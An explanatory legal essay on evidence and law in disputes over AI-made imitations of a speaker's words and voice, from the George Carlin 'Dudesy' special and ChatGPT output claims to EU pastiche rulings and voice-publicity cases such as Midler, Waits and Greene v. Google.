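# Authorship evidence in plagiarism and copyright disputes over AI imitations of a speaker

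## What is in dispute when AI imitates a speaker?

Generative AI can write a script in a particular person's style and read it aloud in a close copy of that person's voice. A speaker who objects to the result may accuse its maker of plagiarism, copyright infringement, or exploiting the speaker's name and voice without permission. Each accusation needs evidence of how the piece was made and what went into it, such as matching passages, training records, statistical comparisons of wording or voices, scores from software built to detect machine writing, drafts, and logs. Most of the litigation is in the United States, and much of it has settled or not gone beyond the opening filings, so no court has tested many of the best-known allegations.

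### The George Carlin special

The comedian George Carlin died in 2008. On January 9, 2024, a podcast called *Dudesy* posted an hour of new stand-up on YouTube under the title "George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead". An imitation of Carlin's voice performed it over a slideshow of what looked like AI-generated pictures. The hosts, the comedian Will Sasso and the writer Chad Kultgen, had presented their show since March 2022 as the creation of an AI, also called Dudesy, with access to their emails, text messages and browsing histories. They said a non-disclosure agreement kept them from naming the company behind the AI, according to Gizmodo's *A Robot George Carlin Standup Special is the Dumbest AI Stunt*.

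The special began with a synthetic voice telling listeners that they were about to hear an impersonation, "not George Carlin". As quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *George Carlin A.I. Imitation Case Reaches Settlement*, the voice then said, "I listened to all of George Carlin's material", and described an attempt to imitate his voice, cadence and attitude.

Carlin's estate sued in federal court in California on January 25. The *Complaint for Damages* (2024) by Main Sequence, Ltd., the company that holds Carlin's rights, contains two claims under the right of publicity (a person's right, mostly under state law, to control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness) and one claim of copyright infringement. The copyright claim assumed that the voiceover was true. The estate alleged that the defendants had made unauthorized copies of five decades of routines by feeding them into a training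 database, and had produced the special from those copies. The estate did not identify any joke in the special that repeated one of Carlin's. It also treated the voiceover as an admission that the defendants had used "thousands of hours" of routines. That figure is hard to reconcile with the recorded catalogue the estate described, which was fourteen HBO specials and almost two dozen albums, or some tens of hours.

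Soon after the filing, the defendants changed their story. Danielle Del, a spokeswoman for Sasso, told the New York Times that Dudesy was a fictional character and that the video was "completely written by Chad Kultgen", as quoted in PC Gamer's *George Carlin's estate sues over ghoulish AI routine*. The technology writer Kyle Orland had already argued that models were not advanced enough to do what the hosts described, according to the ABA Journal's *George Carlin’s estate sues over AI comedy special*, and Gizmodo had found the script too polished for a machine. Del's statement supports them, but they were reasoning from what models could do in early 2024, and that kind of argument weakens as models improve.

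The estate's lawyer, Josh Schiller, did not trust the new account and said that depositions and documents would show how the defendants had made the show. "Who knows what to believe from these defendants?" he asked in a statement to Popular Science, quoted in *Humans actually wrote that fake George Carlin 'AI' standup routine*. The origin of the voice was also unclear. Smithsonian magazine reported that, by Del's account, Kultgen's script was fed into an AI voice generator, but Popular Science reported that the defendants had not yet confirmed using AI for the voice or the pictures.

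The depositions would have mattered a great deal here, but the parties settled on April 1, two months after the defendants gave notice that they had taken the video down (Main Sequence, Ltd. and Dudesy, LLC, *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, 2024). Nobody has disclosed whether the settlement involved any payment, according to TheWrap's *George Carlin Estate Settles Lawsuit With Podcasters Behind Purported AI Comedy Special*.

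On June 18 Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction*. The parties had agreed to the order, so there was no contested ruling. Under the agreed wording, the defendants released the special "in violation of Plaintiffs' rights", but the rights are not specified. The order forbids the defendants to repost the special or to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness without written approval. It contains nothing about training a model on Carlin's routines or writing jokes in his manner. The judge refused to declare that uploads by people outside the case would also violate the order, because the parties had given no basis for binding them.

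### Three questions

The dispute involves three separate questions: who or what produced the piece, whether its maker used the speaker's material, and whether the law protected anything the maker took.

If Del told the truth, the answer to the first question is that a person wrote the script. The second question, which copyright lawyers call copying in fact, stays open, since Kultgen might have studied every special closely or worked from a general memory of how Carlin talked. But the estate's particular theory of copying would be weaker, because if no model wrote the jokes, nobody needed to load the routines into a training database to get them. Cloning the voice would still have required some recordings. The Indiana Lawyer's *George Carlin estate settles with podcasters over fake special* presents the estate's copyright argument as a conditional one, that the defendants violated copyright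 if they made the special the way the voiceover described.

The third question would remain even if the estate had proved large-scale ingestion. Copyright protects expression, meaning the original wording, selection or arrangement in a particular work. It does not protect style, meaning the manner that recurs across a speaker's many works. A listener who hears Carlin's rhythm and attitude in the special has noticed a similarity in style but has not yet identified a protected passage.

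Main Sequence, Ltd. anticipated the first question and pleaded that it made no difference whether an AI had produced the whole special or had helped a human imitate Carlin. That is a fair answer for the publicity claims, because the defendants used Carlin's name and an imitation of his voice either way. It is much weaker for the copyright claim, which rested on the material the defendants had allegedly given the AI.

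### The layers of a podcast

The question "Who made it?" may also have several true answers for one podcast episode. An episode consists of a script, a recorded performance of it, a voice, a manner of delivery and the name it is released under, and a producer can get each from a different source.

The script can come from a language model, an AI system trained on large collections of writing that generates text by predicting what comes next. The producer supplies source documents and instructions about who is speaking. *PodBench* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 800 test cases of this kind, with inputs of up to 21,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and complex instructions for several speakers. In its tests, a model could follow its instructions well and still write a script with little substance.

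A recorded performance is one particular reading, fixed in an audio file. Someone can copy a real one from an old episode or synthesize a new one. *FireRedTTS-2* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that generates dialogue sentence by sentence, using the earlier text and audio as context. Given two turns of an existing conversation, it generates further turns that nobody recorded. At publication, it could generate three minutes of dialogue with four speakers.

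The voice itself, or timbre, is what makes a person recognizable regardless of the words. Cloning it takes little material. The system described in *SoulX-Podcast* (2025) needs a single audio sample and can then speak in that voice in any of its supported dialects. In Xie and colleagues' system, software converts the sample into a string of speech tokens and places it beside a transcript of the sample and the new text. The model then continues the string, speaking the new text in the same voice, and the software trims off the original sample.

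Delivery, meaning rhythm and intonation, can be separated from timbre. *FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes the two from different recordings. The system first uses one speaker's timbre to make a blurred spectrogram, a chart of the energy in a sound at each pitch over time, and then sharpens it with the rhythm and intonation of the other recording. Xie and colleagues instead tuned their model on roughly 50 hours of speech from two podcast hosts. They report that it matches the hosts' "distinctive speaking styles", but the evaluation they describe for that version measured intelligibility and naturalness, not similarity of style.

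The name needs no model at all. Someone types it into a title, or puts a gray ponytail on a thumbnail.

Producers no longer have to assemble these parts by hand. Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) describes an AI assistant, available since September 2026, that appears able to research a show, record it with artificial voices and host it on Meta's servers. Podnews found more than 20 such shows.

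Evidence about one layer is therefore not evidence about the next. Proving that the voice in the Carlin special is synthetic does not show who wrote the jokes. Nor does a real voice show that a person wrote the words, since a host can read out a script that a model wrote.

### Plagiarism, false attribution and copyright infringement

People who feel robbed by an imitation often call it plagiarism. Plagiarism is presenting another's words or ideas as one's own. Authors Alliance's *Moving Toward a “Moral Right” of Attribution in U.S. Copyright Law* (2016) defines it as the unattributed use of another's work and notes that many fields have strong norms and policies against it. Plagiarism breaches professional or academic rules but is not in itself a legal claim, although many unattributed uses also infringe copyright. A hypothetical podcaster who reads out a page from an 1850 sermon as a personal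 reflection commits only plagiarism, because the copyright expired long ago and the podcaster takes false credit without falsely attributing words to anyone else.

A copy can infringe copyright even when it credits the author correctly. In another invented case, a fan uploads a host's entire episode to a different site without permission and names the host as its author in the first line. The upload is still an unauthorized copy, even though nobody is deceived about whose work it is.

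False attribution is the reverse of plagiarism, because the maker passes off their own work, or a machine's, as the speaker's. According to Podnews' *The cloned podcast that carried on publishing* (2026), the podcaster Sanderson Jones had stopped making a show when someone hijacked the account, moved the show to another hosting company, cloned Jones's voice and released new episodes. The episodes earned $1,293, which the hosting company eventually paid to Jones. The impostor could have done all this without repeating a sentence from the old episodes.

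American law has no single rule for such cases. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Moral Rights Report* (2019) describes the right of attribution as an author's right to receive credit for their own work, protected in the United States by various federal and state laws. Jones's complaint concerned credit for work that Jones had not done.

An English case on false attribution predates generative AI. In 1997 the London *Evening Standard* began a weekly parody headed "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", beside a photograph of Clark, a politician and well-known diarist. A short introduction named the journalist Peter Bradshaw, in capitals, as the person imagining the entries. Clark sued for false attribution under the 1988 copyright act and for passing off, the English claim for misrepresenting goods or work as someone else's. According to *Law report* (O'Hanlon, 1998), Mr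 Justice Lightman held that a substantial number of readers would take Clark for the author and granted an injunction. He considered evidence from witnesses who had been misled and evidence on how closely people read the newspaper, but reached the same view without the witnesses' accounts of their mistake. Parody remained lawful, and the newspaper could continue the series if it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough and did not attribute the pieces to Clark.

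*Dudesy* similarly gave its audience conflicting messages, with Carlin's name in the title and a disclaimer in the opening seconds. No American court decided whether the disclaimer was enough. Carlin's daughter Kelly made much the same distinction as the English judge, telling Gizmodo that the makers could call the piece "Carlin-esque" or "in the style of", and should "take his name off of it". If Del's account is right, the special carried a second false credit, because the hosts had presented a man's writing as the work of an AI.

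Carlin faced this problem while he was alive. In 1999 a sentimental essay, "The Paradox of Our Time in History", circulated by email under his name, and the comedian posted a denial on the front page of his website. He wrote that devoted fans would probably spot a fake by its tone of voice, but that "a casual fan has no way of knowing".

### What a likelihood ratio measures

Analysts who compare scripts or voices try to quantify the judgment a devoted fan makes by ear. They usually use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one stated hypothesis than under its rival.

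Suppose, to invent an example, that a host has the habit of ending stories with a question and then answering it in one word. The habit is present in 80% of the host's known episodes and in 4% of episodes by comparable presenters. It also turns up in a disputed episode. The first hypothesis is that the host composed the episode, the second that some comparable presenter did, and the ratio is

0.80 / 0.04 = 20.

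An analyst may properly report that the habit is 20 times as likely if the host wrote the episode as if another presenter did.

A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 gives a 95% chance (20/21) that the host was responsible only if the two hypotheses were equally likely before anyone looked at the habit. In general, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If 100 presenters, including the host, were equally likely to have made the episode, the odds on the host start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, or about 17%. The probability is this low because, at a rate of 4%, about four of the 99 other presenters would also be expected to show the habit in a given episode.

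Other facts can raise the probability just as much. If account records had already made the odds 9 to 1 that the host wrote the script, the same habit would again multiply the odds by 20, to 180 to 1, or more than 99%. Because the habit is one of wording, all of these percentages are about who wrote the script, which someone else or a cloned voice may have spoken.

The choice of rival matters at least as much when the suspected author is an imitator. The 4% figure describes presenters who are not imitating the host, so it may not hold for a model instructed to sound like the host. If the habit appeared in 80% of the model's scripts, as it does in the host's, the ratio would be 0.80 / 0.80 = 1, and the habit would not help to tell the two apart. If the model overused the habit and included it in 96% of its scripts, the ratio would fall to about 0.83, and finding the habit in the disputed episode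 would be slight evidence against the host's authorship.

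## Does copyright protect a speaker's style?

Suppose the host in the last example could prove that an imitator studied old episodes and deliberately copied the host's habit of ending a story with a question and a one-word answer. A copyright claim based on that habit alone would still fail, because the host has to point to something more specific than a manner of speaking. Lawyers disagree about how specific it has to be.

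### Ideas and expression

Under section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, copyright does not extend to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. Courts usually shorten this to the rule that copyright protects expression but not the ideas behind it. Two comedians can both complain about airline food without infringing each other's copyright if they use different words and jokes.

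The Copyright Act does not list style among the things it leaves unprotected, but judges have excluded it by treating a manner of writing as an idea, or as a method that anyone may use to make something new. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) cites three such decisions. In Douglas v. Osteen (2009), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia wrote that the Act does not protect "a particular writing style or literary method". In Whitehead v. CBS/Viacom (2004), a trial judge in Washington, DC, held that a writing style "standing alone" gets no protection, though similar styles may add to the overall similarity of two works. In Tangle v. Aritzia (2023), a California trial judge wrote, "Style, no matter how creative, is an idea".

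Other courts have said much the same, but these three decisions are not strong precedents. Douglas is an unpublished opinion, which does not bind later panels of the same court. Whitehead is a trial court decision. In January 2025, six months after the Copyright Office published its report, an appeals court reversed the copyright ruling in Tangle.

Tangle holds copyrights in sculptures made of 17 or 18 identical curved tubes, joined so that owners can twist them into different poses. Aritzia, a clothing chain, decorated its shop windows with much larger sculptures made of 18 such tubes. The trial judge dismissed Tangle's claim, reasoning that the company had to allege infringement of a "specific, fixed, protected work" (quoted in Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *A New Twist on Copyrightability*). In *Tangle, Inc. v. Aritzia, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the number, shape and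 joints of the tubes might each be free to use, but held that copyright could protect Tangle's selection and arrangement of them. The judges did not discuss style, and their ruling does not make a general manner protectable. A claimant relying on the ruling would do best to avoid the word "style", list the choices combined in a particular work, and show that the defendant combined them in the same way.

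The policy argument for leaving style unprotected is that later creators need to use it, as Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the U.S. Copyright Office. The Authors Guild replied, in effect, that AI had changed the situation, because a human imitator needs time and skill while an AI system can produce unlimited imitations. The Office took the harm from AI imitations seriously but recommended against protecting style in a new federal law on digital replicas, partly because an artist's style is hard to define apart from particular works. It said it might revisit the recommendation if existing remedies prove inadequate.

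The Office also identified two ways a request for something "in the style of" an artist could lead to infringement. The output might reproduce protected elements of a particular work, or the developer might have infringed by copying the artist's works to train the system, even if the output imitates only the artist's style. Carlin's estate alleged the second kind of infringement.

### Style across several works

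Answering a question in a single word becomes part of a host's style only when the host does it week after week. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in comments to the U.S. Copyright Office that a style is "far too abstract" to own if people can identify it only by considering several works together. Samuelson also argued that protecting the stylistic features of a single work would be hard to reconcile with section 102(b).

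In *Elements of Style*, Benjamin Sobel (2024) calls the slogan "you can't copyright style" meaningless at best, because "style" can refer to a whole genre, one artist's manner, or the look of one picture. Sobel defines style as the cumulative effect of many expressive choices. Anyone may be free to make each choice on its own, but courts have long accepted that a combination of unprotected elements can be protected expression.

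The leading example is Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures (1987). The artist Saul Steinberg had drawn a *New Yorker* cover showing Manhattan large in the foreground and the rest of the world as a few shapes beyond the Hudson River. Columbia later used a similar drawing of the city for a film poster. The judge ruled for Steinberg without a trial, citing the "striking stylistic relationship" between the two pictures and calling style "one ingredient of 'expression'". This is good evidence that style can count, but the judge was comparing the poster with one drawing and also cited details such as the vantage point, the lettering, the coloring of the horizon, and façades and cars that a viewer could mistake for Steinberg's. A picture of an unrelated subject in Steinberg's sketchy line would have copied his style without copying any of those details.

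Steinberg does not refute Samuelson's main point, because the case did not involve a style spread over several works. Trial courts in New York have mostly refused to let claimants combine their works to show similarity. In Hayuk v. Starbucks (2016), a painter of brightly colored geometric patterns alleged that an advertising campaign had taken the "total concept and feel" of several of her paintings. The judge dismissed the claim because the painter had to show similarity to a particular painting.

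Sobel points out that no appeals court has endorsed this refusal in a precedential opinion, and that other courts have pooled works. In 1995 a federal court in California barred a Honda commercial featuring a suave spy in a tuxedo because it was too close to James Bond, whose traits had developed over sixteen films. An appeals court held in 2015 that copyright protected the Batmobile, although the car had looked different in the comics, the television series and the film. Another appeals court added up what a trivia book's 643 questions had taken from 84 episodes of *Seinfeld*. A trial judge later compared an encyclopedia of Harry Potter's world with all seven novels together.

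These cases would help some podcasters more than others. In the trivia book case, the court added up the fragments of invented material that the book had taken from each episode it used, but a claimant who alleges only a shared manner has no such fragments. The judge in the Harry Potter case considered the novels together because they told one continuous story, as a serialized audio drama does and a weekly interview show does not. Bond and the Batmobile are characters, and under the test in the Batmobile case a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, remain recognizable wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. A comedian who plays an invented character with a name, a costume and a history might meet that test, but a host's own way of talking would fit it much less easily. Sobel also thinks the court got the Bond case wrong, because reminding viewers of James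 Bond is not the same as copying protected expression.

Samuelson's argument also has a weakness, because the number of works a listener has to hear is a poor measure of how abstract the similarity is. If a host told one elaborate story over ten episodes, an imitator who retold the whole story would have taken something quite concrete.

Sobel argues the point with a hypothetical painter who makes 500 canvases and then reprints them in one book. An AI-generated picture might not resemble any single canvas closely enough to infringe it, yet might infringe the book. This is logically possible, but the hypothetical assumes that a jury could find the picture substantially similar to the book, which is the hard part to prove. A host could likewise publish 500 transcripts in one volume and call it a single work, but the manner they share would still be a style rather than protected expression.

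The article is mainly about images, which judges say are harder to break into parts than texts. With a transcript, a court can separate the stories, jokes and sentences from the speaker's way of putting things, so Samuelson's position is probably closer to what most courts would do with scripts. But Sobel is right that calling something style does not settle whether copyright protects it. An imitator who takes a specific combination of choices from a monologue may still infringe.

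### Total concept and feel

A claimant has to prove copying in fact and also substantial similarity, meaning that the imitator took enough protected expression to infringe. Style alone cannot establish substantial similarity, but it can contribute to it.

Federal courts in California and the other western states compare works in two steps, which the Ninth Circuit set out in Tangle. In the extrinsic test, the judge filters out ideas, public-domain material and stock elements common to the subject, then compares the objective features that remain. The judge can dismiss the claim if no reasonable jury could find those features substantially similar. In the intrinsic test, the jury decides whether the works are similar in their "total concept and feel".

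How much similarity a claimant must show depends on how many ways the author could have expressed the idea. If there were many, protection is "broad" and substantial similarity is enough. If there were only a few, protection is "thin" and only a virtually identical copy infringes. The Ninth Circuit allowed Tangle to proceed on the broad standard but accepted that a fuller record might show that its copyright was thin.

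In this scheme, Whitehead is a case about contribution. Suppose two monologues tell the same unusual story with the same turns. They will seem even more alike if both performers use clipped sentences and a deadpan ending. If the judge filters out the story as a stock one, the clipped sentences should not be enough to sustain the claim.

In practice, the two steps conflict. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, whom Sobel quotes, wrote that courts cannot have both analytic dissection and a holistic feeling, and "should stop pretending" that they can. Jurors asked to judge how two routines feel are unlikely to ignore the speaker's manner, even if a judge has ruled that nobody owns it. Style therefore helps a claimant more once the case has got past the judge. A cloned voice may increase the effect, since two recordings in the same voice will feel more alike than their transcripts do.

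### The *Game of Thrones* outputs

In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan had to apply these ideas to AI-generated text. A group of authors had sued OpenAI, alleging that it copied their books to train its models and that some of ChatGPT's answers also infringed. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim about the answers, arguing that the complaint contained no examples to compare with the books. The authors submitted examples when they opposed the motion, and Stein agreed to consider them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

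Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that Stein allowed the claim to proceed on October 27, relying on two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels. The outputs were a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Stein used New York's "more discerning observer" test, which applies to works that mix protected and unprotected elements and counts only similarities in the protected ones. He added that the ordinary observer test, which does not separate them, would have led to the same result.

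IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes Stein as writing that the summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" and did so "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes". For the proposed sequel, he relied on Martin's setting, plot and characters. Neither conclusion depended on ChatGPT's sentences sounding like Martin's. A new story about a plumber in Ohio, written in Martin's prose style, would share none of the elements Stein listed.

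OpenAI compared the outputs with summaries of *New York Times* articles, which Stein had earlier found not to be substantially similar to the originals. Stein distinguished the two in a footnote, explaining that the news summaries had repeated facts and other unprotected material and differed from the articles "in style, tone, length, and sentence structure". The difference in style helped the defendants, but a matching style would not necessarily have helped the newspaper if the summaries had still taken only facts.

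Many podcasts are closer to the news articles than to Martin's novels. A summary of an episode about interest rates can repeat everything the host reported and argued without taking protected expression, as long as it does not follow the host's wording or distinctive arrangement too closely. When a storyteller invents a town and its characters, more of the work is protected, and an AI-generated sequel set in that town might infringe even if it sounded nothing like the storyteller.

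Stein ruled on the pleadings, so he decided only whether a reasonable jury could find for the authors on what they alleged. He did not find that OpenAI had infringed, and he expressly left open fair use, the defense that permits some copying without a license. In September 2026, the parties asked the court for judgment without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is dated September 4, and the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) followed a day later. Reply briefs were due on November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

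### Scripts, unscripted talk and recordings

Federal copyright covers a work only once it is "fixed". This makes speech more complicated than Martin's novels, which were in print long before anyone asked ChatGPT about them. Under the statutory definition, the author must have made or authorized a copy or recording stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a transitory period.

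A script meets copyright's fixation requirement as soon as the host types it, even if nobody ever performs it. Unscripted remarks meet it when someone records them with the speaker's consent. A livestream qualifies if someone authorized to record it does so during the transmission. But if a comedian improvises a routine in a club and nobody records it, the routine has no federal copyright, and an audience member can repeat it without infringing. A secret recording by someone in the audience would not change this, because the comedian did not authorize it.

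It can also be unclear who owns the words in an interview. In Garcia v. Google (2015), which Sobel discusses, an actress claimed copyright in her five-second performance in a film. The appeals court rejected the claim, saying that she had played no role in recording the performance and that separate rights for every performer would create a "legal morass". A dissenting judge thought a minimally creative performance, captured on film, was enough. A podcast guest who improvises answers composes the words as well as performing them, so the guest probably has a better claim than the actress did. Without a written agreement, though, the guest and host could easily disagree about who owns the words.

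A recorded episode usually contains two copyrights, one in the words and one in the sound recording. Under section 114(b), the recording copyright covers only "the actual sounds fixed in the recording". It does not stop anyone from imitating those sounds in a new recording, as long as the new recording consists entirely of independently fixed sounds. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Congress wanted to make clear that "mere imitation" of a recording does not infringe.

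Under section 114(b), someone who has a cloned voice read a new script does not infringe the host's recordings merely because the result sounds like them. If the imitator spliced in two seconds of the host's real laughter, section 114(b) would no longer cover the imitation, because it would not consist entirely of new sounds. The provision also does not affect the copyright in the words, so an imitator who has the cloned voice read last week's script has reproduced that script, even though the audio is new. Copying old episodes to train the voice software is a separate act that would need its own justification.

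Copyright does not protect a voice itself. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a voice as a product of biology, environment and training, and considers it neither a work of authorship nor fixed. A recording fixes only what a person said on one occasion. State publicity law may protect the voice instead.

### One monologue and three imitations

An invented example shows where infringement becomes arguable. A host writes this monologue and records it for a podcast:

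> My father labels everything. The fuse box, fine. The spice jars, fine. Last Christmas I found a label on the label maker. It said LABEL MAKER. I asked him who that was for, and he said, "The next man." So now I think about the next man. He's marrying my mother, he's wearing my father's slippers, and he can find the cumin. Is Dad dying? No. Is he ready? Completely.

An imitator asks a language model for something in the host's style and gets a routine about a dentist:

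> My dentist has a nice fish tank. It had six fish, which I know because I was there for two hours. When I went back in March, there were five, and nobody mentioned it. I don't want a dentist who loses one in six.

This text imitates the host's clipped sentences, deadpan and final one-word answer, but its subject, events and jokes are new. Once a judge sets aside the similarities in style, there is nothing left to compare, so a copyright claim against the text should fail early, even if the imitator had the host's cloned voice read it.

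Another imitator gives the model the host's transcript and asks for a version in different words:

> Every object in my aunt's house has a sticky note on it. I understand the thermostat and the freezer bags. But this summer I picked up the pad of sticky notes, and the top one read STICKY NOTES. When I asked who could possibly need this, she told me it would help my uncle's second wife. My uncle doesn't have a second wife, but she already knows where we keep the paprika.

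The aunt routine shares no full sentence with the original and sounds less like the host than the dentist routine does, but infringement becomes arguable because it follows the same sequence as the original. In both, a relative labels the house, two of the labels make sense, the third is on the labeling equipment, the relative explains that it is for a future spouse, and the speaker imagines that person at home among the spices.

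The imitator would argue that an over-organized relative is a stock figure and that anyone could think of putting a label on a label maker. The host would answer that copyright protects the particular combination, as in Tangle, and that Stein relied on plot and characters even though the outputs were a summary and an outline. There are countless ways to joke about a tidy relative, which favors broad protection. I don't expect every judge to agree, because the routine is short and much of its value lies in one joke. The host would also have to prove copying in fact, since a comedian with a similar aunt might have thought of the routine independently.

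Style could change the outcome here. If the aunt routine also used clipped sentences and ended with a one-word answer, the two pieces would be closer in total concept and feel, and a jury would be more likely to find for the host.

The last imitator has a routine about a roommate and pastes part of the original into the middle:

> My roommate is a very tidy man. Last Christmas I found a label on the label maker. It said LABEL MAKER. I asked him who that was for, and he said, "The next man." So now I think about the next man. I think he'll want the bigger bedroom.

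This imitation copies 35 of the monologue's 70 words in an unbroken run, including its best joke. The claim against it is the strongest of the three, and it would be just as strong if someone read the passage in a monotone. The phrase "the next man" would be too short to protect alone, but the whole passage is not. The imitator's best defense would be fair use, which is easier to argue for a critic who quotes the lines to discuss them than for a rival who uses them to get a laugh.

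### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European courts also look for specific elements, and the EU's highest court has now played down overall impression. On December 4, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided two joined cases about furniture, usually called Mio/konektra. One was a dispute between Mio and the Swedish manufacturer Asplund, whose products included the Palais Royal dining table, according to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU confirms that utilitarian objects are subject to the same originality requirements* (2025). The CJEU held that infringement depends on whether the defendant reproduced creative elements of the protected work "in a recognisable manner".

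According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement*, the ruling treats the same overall visual impression and the work's degree of originality as irrelevant. Under the American approach, by contrast, a jury considers total concept and feel, and some works get thinner protection than others. If European courts apply the same reasoning to scripts, the host would have to identify the creative elements that reappear in the aunt routine, not just show that it "feels like" the original.

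The CJEU discussed stylistic imitation directly in Pelham II, decided on April 14, 2026. Members of the band Kraftwerk had complained for two decades about a German song that looped roughly two seconds of rhythm from their 1977 track "Metall auf Metall". The question was whether the borrowing could qualify as pastiche, which EU copyright law permits alongside caricature and parody. The judges gave pastiche its own meaning, although one of the court's advisers had suggested in an earlier case that there was no need to distinguish between the three, according to The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026).

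According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and engages with that work in a recognizable "artistic or creative dialogue". It need not be funny, and the dialogue may take the form of stylistic imitation or tribute. The pastiche exception does not cover every creative reuse. The test is objective, and it is enough that someone familiar with the earlier work would recognize the pastiche. The CJEU interpreted EU law in response to questions from the German Federal Court of Justice and left that court to apply the test to the sample.

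Pelham II does not give anyone ownership of a style. The CJEU treated imitating a style as a reason to permit the use of protected elements, and noted that only protected elements can require permission, so the dentist routine would need no exception. The maker of the aunt routine might rely on pastiche if listeners who knew the original could tell that the routine was playing with it. IPPT's *CJEU* (2026) gives the operative wording as "overt stylistic imitation", which would be difficult to claim for an imitation meant to pass unnoticed as the host's own work.

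These rulings do not bind British courts, because the CJEU gave them after Brexit took effect. Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned?* (2026) calls the recognizability requirement in Mio/konektra new and potentially significant, and describes the case as a reminder of how UK and EU law have diverged. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a claimant must show that the defendant copied the whole or a substantial part of a work, and the act permits pastiche only as fair dealing. The act protects unscripted speech more broadly than American law does. Spoken words can gain copyright once someone records them, whether or not the speaker agreed, so the comedian whose improvised routine was secretly recorded in a club could have a copyright in the routine in London but not in New York.

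## Which other laws protect a speaker's voice, name and manner?

A copyright claim over the dentist routine should fail even if the host's cloned voice reads it, but the host could still sue over the voice. Most American states recognize a right of publicity, which lets a claimant win without proving that any sentence was copied. The claimant must instead prove that listeners recognize a particular person, and sometimes also what the imitator knew or intended.

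### Midler and Waits

In 1985, Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Midler's manager refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backup singers, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had a license for the song from its copyright owner, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

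In Midler v. Ford (1988), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Bette Midler could sue over a commercial that imitated her singing voice. California's publicity statute did not help her, because the voice in the commercial belonged to another singer, Ula Hedwig. The judges relied instead on common law, which courts develop case by case. They held that an advertiser commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's voice to sell a product, if the voice is distinctive and widely known. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

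Tom Waits, a singer with a famously gravelly voice, refused on principle to make commercials. Frito-Lay's agency modeled a Doritos radio advertisement on one of his songs and hired Stephen Carter, a musician who had spent years perfecting an imitation of Waits. The producer was worried enough to record a second version that sounded less like Waits, and a lawyer warned an agency executive of the risk, but Frito-Lay chose the closer imitation. A jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, and in Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992) the Ninth Circuit upheld all but $100,000 of the damages.

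Frito-Lay had argued that the trial judge should have told the jury that anyone may copy a singer's style. The appeals court thought the judge's instructions were clear enough. They required jurors to decide whether the imitation was so good that people familiar with Waits's voice would believe he was singing. A performer who sang a similar song in a growl would not have met that test if listeners could tell it was someone else.

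Under California common law, a claimant must generally show that the defendant used the claimant's identity to its own advantage, without consent, and caused harm. Under Midler, an imitated voice must also be distinctive and widely known, and the imitation must be deliberate. California's statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, covers anyone who "knowingly" uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. The law varies in other states, some of which have no statute.

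### Greene v. Google

These rules are also at issue in a closely watched case over an AI podcast voice. It concerns David Greene, who hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade and now hosts the political podcast *Left, Right & Center*. In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM, its tool for working with documents, that turns uploaded files into a conversation between two synthetic hosts, one male and one female. TheWrap reported that Greene's friends began writing to ask whether he had licensed his voice.

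Greene sued in a California state court in January 2026. *Complaint* (Greene, 2026) alleged that the male host had the same "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms" as Greene. He brought claims under the publicity statute and the common-law right of publicity, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

The complaint alleges, as separate theories, that Google trained its voice model on recordings of Greene and that it deliberately made the host sound enough like him to fool ordinary listeners, "regardless of the precise technical means used". Google denies the allegations. A company spokesman, José Castañeda, said the voice came from a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

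If true, Google's answer rebuts the first theory more easily than the second, because Ula Hedwig, the singer in Midler, was also a paid professional. If Google chose the actor for a resemblance to Greene, or asked for more of Greene's cadence in the studio, the case would closely resemble Midler. If the actor simply has a similar voice and nobody at Google was thinking of Greene, there was no deliberate imitation. Casting notes and studio directions could settle this, and Google probably has them. The use of an actor also affects the choice of claim, because the Midler court read the statute as covering a person's actual voice and left imitations to common law.

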